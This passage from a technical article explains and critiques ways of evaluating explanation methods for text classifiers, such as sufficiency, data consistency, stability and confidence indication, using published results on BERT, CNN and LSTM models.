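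The performance lost to masking is hard to isolate. In Guide Labs' own evaluation, Steerling-8B came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The model has other features meant to make it interpretable, so the comparison doesn't show how much masking alone lowers performance.

### Confident predictions from meaningless words

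Sufficiency assumes that a model needs the important words to make its prediction. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed one of the least important words from an input for as long as the prediction stayed the same, and found that models often needed very little of the input. One of their models answers questions about a paragraph of text. It answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" correctly with a confidence of 0.78, and gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91 when the question was reduced to the word "did".

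This was a common result. On SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs on which e-SNLI is based, an average of 1.5 words of the hypothesis remained. For pairs where one sentence entails the other, people's accuracy fell from 76.4 per cent with the full text to 27.7 per cent with the remnants. When Feng and colleagues showed people a remnant next to the same number of randomly chosen words, they preferred the remnant only about half the time.

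"Did" is an excellent rationale by the sufficiency formula, with a score of 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13. This result may correctly describe a bad model, even though it looks absurd. Feng and colleagues interpret another example this way, a question about where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl. The paragraph mentions two teams, yet the model stayed confident and correct without the word "Broncos". On their view, an explanation that leaves "Broncos" unmarked is accurate, and the model is at fault.

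A more serious problem is that more than one rationale may be sufficient. Feng and colleagues often found several equally short sets of words from the same input that each preserved the prediction. These sets can't all be the words the model used when it processed the full text, so a good sufficiency score is weak evidence that the model used a particular set.

Feng and colleagues lessened the problem by fine-tuning the models with an objective that rewarded correct predictions on normal inputs and high entropy (a nearly even spread of probability over the possible answers) on the remnants. The average remnant grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words for the reading-comprehension questions and from 1.5 to 2.2 words on SNLI, and accuracy hardly changed. The improvement on SNLI is modest, because two words are still very few for deciding how two sentences are related.

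Redundant evidence, like the two warning signs in Delaunay's medical note, causes the opposite problem by making important words look unimportant. Hooker and colleagues recommend removing progressively more of the input and looking for a sharp drop, which should come once every copy of the evidence is gone. Without retraining, though, this makes the first problem worse, because each removal makes the text stranger.

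### When the explanation method also removes words

Occlusion scores words by removing them, so we would expect it to do well in tests that also remove words, and in some tests it can't fail. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) describes a measure for images that replaces one pixel at a time and correlates the pixels' saliency scores with the resulting drops in the output. If Occlusion uses the same replacement value, its scores are those drops, so the correlation is exactly 1 for any model. This would not be evidence that Occlusion explains the model better than other methods do.

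Yet in the 2020 diagnostic study, Occlusion barely beat random scores for BERT on e-SNLI. The two findings are compatible because the masking curve removes words cumulatively, while Occlusion scores each word by removing it alone from the intact text. After the first step of the test, the text is no longer the one that Occlusion scored. Feng and colleagues observed how quickly such scores can change. In a question about which company won free advertisement, removing one other word turned "advertisement" from the most important word into the least important.

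Shanklin and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a numerical example. A model gives an input with four features a score of 20. Removing feature 1 alone lowers the score by 12, and removing feature 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers it by 3, 2 or 1, respectively. The first explanation in the table scores each feature by this drop, as Occlusion would. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use the two highest-scoring features as the rationale.

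| Saliency scores for features 1 to 4 | Rationale | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The Occlusion scores have a perfect infidelity of 0 because infidelity here also removes one feature at a time. They come last on the other two measures because feature 1 matters mostly in combination with others. Features 1 and 2 by themselves give a score of only 1, while features 3 and 4 by themselves give 6.

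A method therefore benefits more when its own removals closely resemble those of the test. This may be another reason LIME came first in DeYoung and colleagues' experiment, since both LIME and the measures removed several words at once. But outdated scores don't explain why Occlusion did much worse than random on the film reviews.

A developer can reduce the advantage by running the test with a different replacement value or a different number of missing words than the explanation method used.

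### Measures that contradict each other

In the table above, infidelity ranks the explanation in the first row best, sufficiency the second and comprehensiveness the third. Shanklin and colleagues use the table to prove that any two of these measures can rank explanations in opposite orders, which they call rank non-equivalence. The reversals don't depend on an erratic model, since adding a feature never lowers this model's score. But a constructed example only proves that reversals are possible. It doesn't show how often they occur with real classifiers.

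Shanklin and colleagues split each measure into three components to find the source of the disagreement. The comparisons are the altered inputs given to the model. The assessment is the rule that determines which response counts in the explanation's favour. The aggregation combines the assessments into one number. The researchers express eight measures this way, including the following five.

| Measure | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
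|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the rationale | Drop in the model's score | Mean |
| Area over the perturbation curve | The input without its top-ranked features, for several numbers of features | Drop in the model's score | Mean |
| Sufficiency | The rationale alone | Drop in the model's score, with the sign reversed | Mean |
| Infidelity | Randomly altered inputs | Squared error of the predicted change, with the sign reversed | Mean |
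| Faithfulness correlation | The input without a random set of features | The observed drop, paired with the summed saliency scores of the missing features | Correlation |

The reversed signs make higher values better throughout. ROAR doesn't fit the scheme, because it alters the model as well as the input.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that more precise measurement would not remove the disagreement, because each combination of components defines a different quantity. They use credit denials to test how far an explanation's purpose can determine which components to choose. In the United States, a lender that rejects an application must give the applicant its "principal reasons", and those reasons must accurately describe the factors it considered.

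Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to select the reasons given in a notice to a credit applicant. Their method compares the applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve and uses Shapley values to divide the difference in score among factors such as credit history. The notice then names the factors with the largest shares.

The notice should show applicants where they fell short, so Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference profile close to the approval threshold. The bank's researchers allow for such a profile, but their own illustration uses a favourable one at the 75th percentile of every predictor.

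Deciding how to treat factors that interact is harder. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Shapley values assign 2 to each interacting factor, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting either interacting factor would remove the full 4, more than correcting either listed factor would. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check that entry.

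Ranking the factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this case, but it fails when factors are redundant. If either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so both score zero. Shanklin and colleagues do not resolve the question. Their framework identifies the choices a lender would have to defend, but in this case it determines only the reference profile.

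### Whether one measure gives consistent results

Matching the measure to the use only helps if the measure is reliable, that is, if it gives consistent results. Tomsett and colleagues tested this with statistics from psychometrics, the study of psychological tests. They treated each image as an examiner who ranks the same set of saliency methods, and asked how far the examiners agree. Krippendorff's alpha expresses this as

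α = 1 − D_o/D_e,

where D_o is the observed disagreement between the rankings and D_e the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means that every image produces the same ranking of methods, and an alpha of 0 means that the rankings agree no more than random ones would.

They compared four saliency methods and a simple edge detector on one image classifier that was 86 per cent accurate. They measured the single-pixel correlation described above and the area over the perturbation curve, which they computed by removing either the most or the least important pixels first. For each measure, they replaced pixels with either the dataset's average colour or a random colour.

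Tomsett and colleagues concluded that the measures vary widely, depend on details such as the replacement colour and can be unreliable for individual explanations. The measures also did not seem to capture the same property. Shanklin and colleagues would expect disagreement between measures, but their argument doesn't explain why a single measure ranks methods differently from image to image.

This may not be a flaw in the measures, since different methods may suit different images. Even then, the method with the best average over a dataset may not give the best explanation of a particular prediction. The evidence comes from one small image classifier, so the same measures could be more or less reliable on text. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) uses the same statistic and proposes changes to the classifier's training to make such comparisons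 more reliable.

### Do sufficient rationales help a model learn?

If a low sufficiency score means that a rationale contains the information a model needs, then showing the model such rationales in training should help it. Kamp and colleagues tested this with human rationales, using six datasets arranged into 14 tasks and four language models of 110 to 160 million parameters, including BERT. During training, they added a penalty that pushed the model's attention weights towards the words in the rationale.

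The training helped in only about half the cases. Average performance improved on six of the 14 tasks for BERT, seven for Pythia, eight for ModernBERT and six for GPT-Neo. With three training runs per setting, the improvement was consistent in only ten of the 56 combinations of model and task, five of them for BERT. The largest gain highlighted in the paper was in BERT's F1 score for recognising arguments, which rose by 14 per cent on topics absent from its training data but by only 1 per cent on familiar topics.

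Sufficiency did not predict which datasets would benefit from rationales. For BERT, datasets with better sufficiency tended to show larger gains, but the correlation was −0.49 over six data points and not significant (p = 0.33). The correlation was weak or absent for the other three models.

The results for individual texts went against the hypothesis. Kamp and colleagues compared the tenth of texts with the highest sufficiency scores, where removing the surrounding words weakened the prediction most, and the tenth with the lowest. They expected models to do better on the low-scoring texts, because the rationale alone supports the label there. On the task where rationale training had helped BERT most, the trained model was 62 percentage points more accurate on the high-scoring texts. On the task where it had helped least, the gap was 15 points. ModernBERT showed almost no such pattern.

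Part of this result may come from how sufficiency is calculated. Kamp and colleagues compute it from the probability of the correct label in their worked example. When a model misclassifies a text, it assigns that label a low probability. If the probability is 0.2, it can't fall by more than 0.2, however poor the rationale. Texts with high scores will therefore mostly be ones the model classified correctly.

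Kamp and colleagues propose calling sufficiency "contextual impact", because it measures what the rest of the text adds to the rationale or takes away from it. In a film review from their data, the model gave the phrase "the greatest family-oriented" a higher probability of being positive than the full sentence, because the other words shifted the prediction towards negative. On this reading, researchers can still use sufficiency to compare explanation methods on the same model and texts, but a single score doesn't show how informative a rationale is.

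## Data consistency: similar inputs should get similar explanations

Data consistency compares explanations of intact texts, so unlike removal tests, it doesn't depend on how a model responds to damaged text. The explanations should be similar when the model processes the texts similarly and differ when it doesn't. If they don't follow this pattern, they probably reflect something other than the model's reasoning, such as noise in the explanation method. Atanasova and colleagues measure data consistency as a correlation from −1 to 1, where higher is better.

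### Computing the correlation

The calculation has four steps.

1. Run the model on two texts and record its activations, the values that the network's units produce on the way to the output.
2. Subtract one set of activations from the other, take absolute values and average them over the layers and units. The result is the activation distance.
3. Subtract the saliency scores of one text from those of the other, again taking absolute values, to get the saliency distance. The scores are those for the correct label.
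4. Repeat this for many pairs of texts and compute Spearman's rank correlation between the two lists of distances.

Spearman's correlation replaces each distance with its rank. If d is the difference between a pair's two ranks and n the number of pairs, then, as long as there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)).

Here is an invented example with four pairs of texts.

| Pair | Activation distance | Rank | Saliency distance | Rank | d |
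|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.2 | 2 | 0.20 | 3 | −1 |
| C | 0.5 | 3 | 0.15 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 0.9 | 4 | 0.60 | 4 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The correlation is below 1 because the model processed the texts in pair B more similarly than those in pair C, but the explanations for pair B differed more.

Atanasova and colleagues chose ranks because the more familiar Pearson correlation only measures how well a straight line fits, and doubling the activation distance need not double the saliency distance. Ranks also make the units irrelevant, so a method with tiny saliency scores is not at a disadvantage. They also rescaled the differences because some methods' scores are very small, but rescaling the final distances would not change their ranks or the correlation.

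Comparing activations instead of predictions matters when a classifier gives two film reviews the same probability, one because of the word "superb" and the other because it mentions Streep. A test based on predictions would require identical explanations, but the activations can show that the model processed the two reviews differently.

#### Which pairs to compare

The e-SNLI test set has 9,824 texts, which can form about 48 million pairs. Atanasova and colleagues used 4,000 pairs per dataset. They took the 2,000 pairs with the most words in common and drew the other 2,000 at random from the rest. A purely random sample would consist almost entirely of unrelated texts, so it would be of little use for testing how a method treats similar ones.

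A model may process two texts differently even if they share many words. SNLI combines each premise with three hypotheses, normally one for each label, so many of the high-overlap pairs probably share a premise but have different labels. These pairs are useful because they can expose a method whose scores depend on the wording rather than on how the model processes it.

The film reviews are a weaker test because there are only 199 of them. Each review appears in about 40 of the 4,000 pairs on average, so one unusual review can affect many pairs, and p-values that treat the pairs as independent make the results look more certain than they are.

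#### Texts of different lengths

Subtraction requires two lists of equal length, but texts rarely have the same number of words. For the LSTM, Atanasova and colleagues kept only the output activation that the network uses for its prediction, because the number of other activations varies with text length. They do not explain how they subtracted saliency scores for texts of different lengths. They could have padded the shorter list with zeros or cut the longer one. With padding, comparing a 300-word review with a 900-word one would mean comparing 600 of the longer review's scores with zero, so the result would depend heavily on length.

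Word order causes a problem even when two texts have the same length. Suppose a method gives "superb" 0.6, "Streep" 0.3, "drags" −0.4 and every other word zero, both in "The plot drags but Streep is superb" and in "Streep is superb but the plot drags". Subtracting the scores position by position compares "drags" with "superb" twice, and the average distance is 0.37 instead of zero. Matching words instead of positions would avoid this, but it would need a rule for words that appear in only one text.

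### Low and uneven scores

The table shows the correlations for five of the nine method variants, using the L2 norm for the two gradient methods.

| Network and dataset | Random | LIME | Shapley sampling | Occlusion | InputXGradient | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, e-SNLI | 0.047 | 0.372 | 0.285 | 0.215 | 0.399 | 0.404 |
| BERT, film reviews | 0.127 | 0.236 | 0.078 | 0.003 | 0.028 | 0.019 |
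| BERT, tweets | 0.121 | 0.413 | 0.308 | 0.235 | 0.247 | 0.255 |
| CNN, e-SNLI | 0.018 | 0.000 | 0.015 | −0.076 | 0.399 | 0.391 |
| CNN, film reviews | 0.115 | 0.400 | −0.428 | −0.357 | 0.428 | 0.432 |
| CNN, tweets | 0.008 | 0.023 | 0.037 | 0.041 | −0.076 | −0.102 |
| LSTM, e-SNLI | 0.018 | 0.415 | 0.398 | 0.363 | 0.183 | 0.169 |
| LSTM, film reviews | 0.037 | 0.079 | 0.230 | 0.429 | −0.175 | −0.214 |
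| LSTM, tweets | 0.016 | 0.207 | 0.205 | 0.237 | 0.089 | 0.115 |

Atanasova and colleagues describe the correlations as low to moderate. Even at the highest correlation, 0.432, activation distances account for only about 19 per cent of the variation in the ranks of the saliency distances. With BERT, several methods score well above random on e-SNLI, but LIME is the only one of the nine variants that beats random on the film reviews.

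LIME is also the steadiest method, with a higher correlation than random saliency in eight of the nine rows, although the margin is tiny for the CNN on tweets. The two gradient methods beat random saliency in six rows. They do well for the CNN on e-SNLI and the film reviews, but their correlations are negative for the same network on tweets. The choice of method therefore depends on the network and the task, even more than it does for faithfulness.

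The lowest correlation is −0.428, for Shapley value sampling with the CNN on the film reviews. The more alike the CNN processed two reviews, the more their Shapley scores tended to differ. The correlation for occlusion is also negative. The paper does not explain why. Review length may be involved. The Shapley values of a text add up to a fixed change in the output, and in a long review that change is divided among more words, so two long reviews could have a small saliency distance because all their scores are small. This would produce a negative correlation only if the CNN's activations also differed more between long reviews, which cannot be determined from the published figures.

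Length could also explain why random saliency reaches 0.127 for BERT on the film reviews. Over 4,000 independent pairs, chance alone would rarely move the correlation more than about 0.03 from zero. If shorter explanations are padded with zeros and random scores lie between 0 and 1, two random scores differ by a third on average, but a random score differs from a padding zero by a half. Random explanations would then be further apart for reviews of very different lengths, and the activations might be too. This is a guess, because the padding is an assumption.

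#### Two problems with the published figures

One result missing from the table is almost certainly wrong. For BERT on e-SNLI, plain Saliency with the L2 norm has a correlation of 0.027, compared with 0.404 for Guided Backpropagation. The two methods should compute the same gradients in BERT, and their averages over all five properties differ by only 0.001. The averages could hardly be so close if they differed by 0.377 on one property, so the correct figure is probably about 0.4.

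The p-values also suggest that the results varied a lot between training runs. For BERT on e-SNLI, Saliency with the mean has a slightly higher correlation than LIME (0.378 against 0.372) but a much larger p-value (about 10⁻⁵⁷ against 10⁻⁹⁰). With the same number of pairs, the higher correlation should have the smaller p-value. This could happen if both numbers are averages over the five trained copies of BERT, because one copy with a low correlation can dominate an average p-value. Occlusion's correlation of 0.215 has a p-value of 0.096, so at least one copy probably had a correlation near zero. Unlike the faithfulness results, these have no standard deviations, so small differences between methods mean little.

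### Comparing two models on the same text

Rationale consistency applies the same test to two models and one text. It uses saliency scores and, despite its name, does not require a selected rationale. Atanasova and colleagues run two copies of a network on each text and correlate the distance between their activations with the distance between their saliency scores. They use both trained and untrained copies, so that some pairs process the text similarly and others do not. They do not compare different architectures, because a CNN and a Transformer can be expected to process text differently.

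The two texts in a data consistency test can differ in length, but here both lists of scores belong to the same words, so length and word order cause no problems. A low correlation would suggest that a method is insensitive to how the model reached its prediction.

| Method | BERT, e-SNLI | CNN, e-SNLI | LSTM, e-SNLI | BERT, film reviews | CNN, film reviews | LSTM, film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
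| Random saliency | −0.004 | −0.003 | 0.004 | −0.035 | 0.426 | 0.002 |
| LIME | 0.519 | 0.790 | 0.700 | 0.269 | 0.584 | 0.178 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.310 | 0.789 | 0.657 | 0.234 | 0.537 | 0.382 |
| Occlusion | 0.215 | 0.730 | 0.697 | 0.341 | 0.528 | 0.498 |
| Guided Backpropagation, L2 norm | 0.297 | 0.819 | 0.663 | 0.409 | 0.578 | 0.139 |
| InputXGradient, mean | −0.102 | 0.136 | 0.026 | 0.426 | 0.331 | −0.032 |

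Most of these correlations are higher than those for data consistency, especially for the CNN and LSTM on e-SNLI. Atanasova and colleagues find no single best method. For the LSTM, their figures show Occlusion as the best only on the film reviews, although they write that it is the best on all three tasks. On e-SNLI, LIME scores slightly higher than Occlusion (0.700 against 0.697), and on the tweets, plain Saliency with the mean scores much higher (0.667 against 0.454).

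Including untrained networks may make high scores easier to get. A trained and an untrained network probably differ a lot in both activations and saliency scores, while two trained networks differ less. A method could get a high correlation just by giving trained and untrained networks different scores, even if it missed every difference between trained ones. Separate correlations for the trained pairs would show whether this happened, but the study doesn't report them.

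Activations are also harder to compare between models than within one. When two CNNs start from different random weights, the unit that detects praise might be number 12 in one and number 40 in the other. Subtracting their activations unit by unit would then give a large distance even if the two networks work the same way. This is less of a problem for the trained copies of BERT because they all start from the same pre-trained weights.

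#### Why does random saliency reach 0.426?

Random scores contain no information about either network, so their rationale consistency should be close to zero. It is, except for the CNN on the film reviews, where random saliency reaches 0.426. That is higher than two of the nine real variants, InputXGradient and Guided Backpropagation with the mean (0.331 and 0.373). Every variant has a correlation of at least 0.331 in this setting, even those near zero elsewhere, so something other than the explanations probably raised all the correlations.

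A correlation and its p-value together determine the number of comparisons used. On the film reviews, they imply about 2,400 comparisons for the CNN but only about 1,800 for BERT and the LSTM, so the CNN's comparisons must have been set up differently. If some of them accidentally compared a network with itself, both the activation distance and the saliency distance would be zero, and even random scores would show a correlation. One such comparison in six would be enough to produce a correlation of about 0.42. This is a conjecture that the published figures can't confirm.

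A high correlation is evidence of a good explanation only if random saliency does much worse in the same setting. On the film reviews, LIME's rationale consistency is higher for the CNN (0.584) than for BERT (0.269), but it exceeds the random baseline by more for BERT (0.304) than for the CNN (0.158).

### Changing one input slightly

Researchers can create similar texts by slightly changing an input, rather than searching a dataset for them, and then check whether the explanation stays the same. This tests stability near one input, so it can evaluate a single explanation, whereas the correlation describes a method's behaviour over a whole dataset.

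A common measure comes from the mathematical idea of local Lipschitz continuity, which David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola applied to explanations in 2018. If e(x) is the list of saliency scores for input x, and x′ is an altered input close to x, the measure is

L(x) = the largest value of ‖e(x′) − e(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖ over all such x′.

The bars stand for the length of a vector, usually the L2 norm. A value of 5 means that the explanation can change up to five times as much as the input. Sensitivity, which Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, leaves out the division and takes the largest change in the explanation within a fixed distance of x. Both measures use the worst case, so a single bad x′ is enough for a poor score.

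These measures suit images and tables, where a researcher can change a value by 1 per cent, but words don't allow such small changes. Adding a little noise to the embeddings may produce something that doesn't correspond to any actual text. Replacing a word with a synonym may change the meaning more than intended. Saliency methods can disagree with one another, so Ding and Koehn (2021) test them in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*. One of their tests, input consistency, checks whether a method gives similar explanations for similar inputs.

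For rationales, one can compare the words selected before and after the input changes. *A Fine-grained Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Neural NLP* (2022) uses this comparison as a metric for sentiment analysis, textual similarity and reading comprehension, in both English and Chinese. If "superb" is replaced with "excellent" in a review, a stable explanation would change from "Streep is superb" to "Streep is excellent". A switch to "the plot drags" would show that the explanation is unstable.

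#### Stability and repeatability in 2026

A preliminary check can test whether a method gives the same explanation when run twice on the same input. Plain gradients always pass because their calculation involves no randomness. LIME and Shapley value sampling use randomly altered inputs, so their scores vary between runs. This variation also puts these methods at a disadvantage in the data consistency test, because it adds to the distance between explanations even when the model processes two texts identically.

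In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) measured the stability and repeatability of explanations for a model's uncertainty rather than its predictions. They ran a network many times with random units or connections switched off, explained each output, and recorded how much each input feature's score varied between runs. They counted a feature with widely varying scores as a source of uncertainty.

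Their stability measure, relative input stability, is a Lipschitz measure that uses proportional changes:

RIS = the largest value of ‖(e(x′) − e(x)) / e(x)‖ / ‖(x′ − x) / x‖.

The inner divisions are done entry by entry. For an input with one feature, a 1 per cent change that alters the explanation by 20 per cent gives an RIS of 20. Schiller and colleagues approximated the largest value with 50 altered copies of each input. To test repeatability, they explained the same input again with different random seeds and compared the scores using cosine similarity, which measures how close two vectors are in direction, and Spearman's rank correlation.

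The following results are for a small network that predicts the quality of wine from 11 measurements, with random units switched off.

| Explanation method | RIS (lower is better) | Repeatability, cosine | Repeatability, ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 24.1 | 0.976 | 0.961 |
| Integrated Gradients | 25.9 | 0.979 | 0.967 |
| InputXGradient | 26.2 | 0.979 | 0.966 |
| SHAP (Shapley value sampling) | 4.5 | 0.964 | 0.005 |
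| LIME | 510.4 | 0.947 | 0.128 |

SHAP has the best stability by far, yet running it twice on the same input gives two unrelated rankings of the 11 features. Cosine similarity doesn't reveal this because SHAP spread the uncertainty almost evenly over the features. The entropy of its scores was 2.378, and perfectly even scores would give ln 11 = 2.398. Two nearly even sets of scores have a cosine similarity close to 1 even when their rankings are random. LIME's scores are almost as even, but its RIS is the worst in the table, so evenness alone doesn't produce a low RIS.

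This is not a fair test of SHAP and LIME as explanations of predictions, because the way Schiller and colleagues derive uncertainty from varying scores is only valid for methods without random sampling. They deliberately included both methods to see whether the measures would detect the problem. Rank repeatability did, but RIS gave SHAP the better score.

RIS was also unreliable. Schiller and colleagues tested how consistently each measure ranked the methods across test inputs. On the wine data, the average rank correlation between inputs was only 0.136 for RIS, compared with 0.762 for rank repeatability. The standard deviation of RIS values across inputs was nearly nine times the mean. Dividing by e(x) may contribute to this variation, since a score that rises from 0.001 to 0.011 has grown by 1,000 per cent even though neither value matters much. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits,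 nearly every method had an RIS close to zero, so the measure hardly separated them.

### What if the model itself is unstable?

All of these tests rely on the assumption that an explanation should stay the same when the input barely changes. But even a small change to the input can change the model's reasoning, and a faithful explanation then has to change as well.

Suppose a classifier has learned to associate the name "Streep" with positive reviews. It gives "Streep is superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive, mainly because of the name. It gives "Blanchett is superb" the same probability, but because of the word "superb". A faithful method would rank "Streep" first in one text and "superb" first in the other. A Lipschitz measure would count this difference as instability and give a better score to a method that ranked "superb" first both times, even though those rankings would obscure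 the model's reliance on the name.

One response is to require stability only when the prediction stays the same. *COSE* (Daroya, Sun and Maji, 2023) does this for images. The saliency maps for an image and its altered copy should be similar if the classifier gives both the same class, and different if it doesn't. COSE combines the scores for the two cases with a harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low. A method that scores 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second would get 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18.

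Schiller and colleagues use a similar condition, keeping an altered input only if it barely changes the model's uncertainty. Neither condition helps with the Streep example, because the model gives both texts the same label with the same probability, even though the reasons for the label differ.

Comparing activations is a better response, because activations can differ when predictions don't. If swapping the names makes the network process the sentence very differently, the activation distance is large, so a large saliency distance counts as correct under the correlation. The test therefore no longer requires explanations to stay stable when the model's processing changes.

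But activations are an imperfect measure of reasoning, because they also reflect information that the model represents but doesn't use for its decision. A model might classify a review of a war film and a review of a musical as positive because both contain the word "superb", and a faithful method would give both the same kind of explanation. Their activations would still differ because the subjects differ, so the similar explanations would lower the method's correlation. Averaging over all layers makes this more likely, because the early layers stay close to the individual words.

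Conversely, a small difference in activations can go with a large difference in the correct explanation. For example, suppose a network has a single unit that outputs x − 1 if x is above 1 and zero otherwise. At x = 1.01 the unit outputs 0.01 and its gradient is 1, while at x = 0.99 both are zero. Both gradients are correct, but this pair would lower the data consistency of a gradient method because the activations differ by only 0.01.

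A developer can therefore check the model directly by running a removal test on each text in a suspicious pair. If masking "Streep" lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.60, but masking "Blanchett" lowers it only to 0.93, the model probably did treat the two names differently, and the change in the explanation was justified.

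## Confidence indication: reading the model's confidence off the explanation

The masking curve uses only the order of the saliency scores, so it can't show whether their sizes mean anything. Confidence indication tests the sizes. If a classifier makes one prediction with 97 per cent confidence and another with 55 per cent, the two explanations should differ, even if the same word ranks first in both.

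Atanasova and colleagues reason that when a model's confidence is high, it has detected a pattern typical of one class. The words in that pattern should have high positive scores for the predicted class and strongly negative scores for the others. When confidence is low, no word should have a high score for any class.

A classifier already outputs its confidence with every label, so the test checks whether the explanation gives an accurate impression of that confidence. *Explainability and uncertainty* (Salvi, Seoni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on medical AI, warns that explanations often come without any measure of uncertainty, which could make readers overconfident.

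### From saliency scores to a predicted confidence

For a task with two classes, the calculation has four steps.

1. Compute every word's saliency score for both classes.
2. Subtract each word's score for the other class from its score for the predicted class, and add up the differences. The total is the saliency distance.
3. On one part of the texts, fit a logistic regression that predicts the model's confidence from the saliency distance.
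4. Predict the confidence for the remaining texts and average the absolute errors. Lower is better.

Atanasova and colleagues repeat the last two steps for five splits of the data. Logistic regression normally predicts a category, and they don't explain how they adapted it to a number. The natural reading is that they fitted the curve

predicted confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × distance)),

where the regression chooses a and b.

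Here is an invented example with two short reviews, using a = 0.22 and b = 1.82.

| Review | Scores for the predicted class | Scores for the other class | Saliency distance | Confidence | Predicted confidence | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Superb, moving film" | 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 | −0.5, 0, 0 | 1.3 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| "Watchable enough film" | 0.1, 0.1, 0 | 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

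The mean absolute error is 0.045.

With three or more classes, each word has one difference for each class the model did not predict. The regression uses the maximum, minimum and mean of these differences, each totalled over the words. If a word in an e-SNLI pair scores 0.6 for "entailment" (the predicted label), 0.1 for "neutral" and −0.3 for "contradiction", its differences are 0.5 and 0.9. The word adds 0.9 to the total of the maximums, 0.5 to the total of the minimums and 0.7 to the total of the means.

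### Why low-confidence texts need extra weight

A regression can get a low error without using the explanations. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.98 on 90 texts and 0.50 on the other ten. Predicting the average, 0.932, for every text gives a mean absolute error of only 0.086. Atanasova and colleagues ran into this problem with BERT, whose confidence is nearly always very high.

To correct this, they up-sampled the low-confidence texts. They divided the confidence scale into ten intervals and duplicated randomly chosen training texts in each until it had as many as the fullest one. (Some intervals stay empty, since the predicted class of a three-class model always has a probability of at least a third.) In the example, the regression would now be trained on equal numbers of texts at 0.98 and 0.50. If the explanations contained no information about confidence, it would predict 0.74 for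 every text, with an error of 0.24.

Up-sampling therefore raises the penalty for uninformative explanations. It also raises the error of nearly every method, which would be explained by the paper's description of up-sampling only the training texts. The model is still confident about most test texts, so the average error depends little on the rare uncertain ones, where a reader most needs the explanation to be right. The paper doesn't report separate errors for each confidence interval, which would show how well the methods do on uncertain texts.

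### Results

These are the errors for BERT on e-SNLI, averaged over five training runs, with the standard deviation in brackets for the up-sampled version.

| Method | Error | Error after up-sampling |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.068 | 0.136 (0.028) |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.071 | 0.158 (0.029) |
| Occlusion | 0.074 | 0.224 (0.006) |
| InputXGradient, mean | 0.079 | 0.242 (0.006) |
| Guided Backpropagation, mean | 0.080 | 0.242 (0.008) |
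| InputXGradient, L2 norm | 0.078 | 0.258 (0.007) |
| Guided Backpropagation, L2 norm | 0.078 | 0.258 (0.007) |
| Saliency, L2 norm | 0.078 | 0.259 (0.007) |
| Saliency, mean | 0.078 | 0.269 (0.004) |
| Random saliency | 0.087 | 0.276 (0.005) |

Without up-sampling, all the methods have similar errors. With up-sampling, LIME's error is half that of random saliency, while the gradient methods' errors are 3 to 12 per cent lower than random. The difference between LIME and Shapley value sampling is smaller than either standard deviation, so it is uncertain which is better. The gradient variants with the L2 norm, which did best on faithfulness, are among the worst on confidence indication.

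Even LIME can be far off on a single text. Its largest error after up-sampling averaged 0.395, slightly more than the 0.377 for random saliency.

The other networks and datasets give a similar picture. All the errors below are after up-sampling.

| Network and dataset | Shapley sampling | LIME | Occlusion | InputXGradient, mean | InputXGradient, L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, e-SNLI | 0.158 | 0.136 | 0.224 | 0.242 | 0.258 |
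| BERT, film reviews | 0.120 | 0.184 | 0.196 | 0.198 | 0.193 |
| BERT, tweets | 0.169 | 0.232 | 0.247 | 0.237 | 0.252 |
| CNN, e-SNLI | 0.133 | 0.190 | 0.176 | 0.153 | 0.225 |
| CNN, film reviews | 0.085 | 0.156 | 0.160 | 0.071 | 0.160 |
| CNN, tweets | 0.148 | 0.202 | 0.250 | 0.135 | 0.248 |
| LSTM, e-SNLI | 0.131 | 0.145 | 0.172 | 0.193 | 0.195 |
| LSTM, film reviews | 0.160 | 0.209 | 0.216 | 0.201 | 0.201 |
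| LSTM, tweets | 0.147 | 0.218 | 0.259 | 0.268 | 0.273 |

Shapley value sampling has the lowest error of all nine variants in six rows and the second lowest in the other three. Surprisingly, InputXGradient with the mean has the lowest error for the CNN on film reviews and tweets, although it did badly on most other properties.

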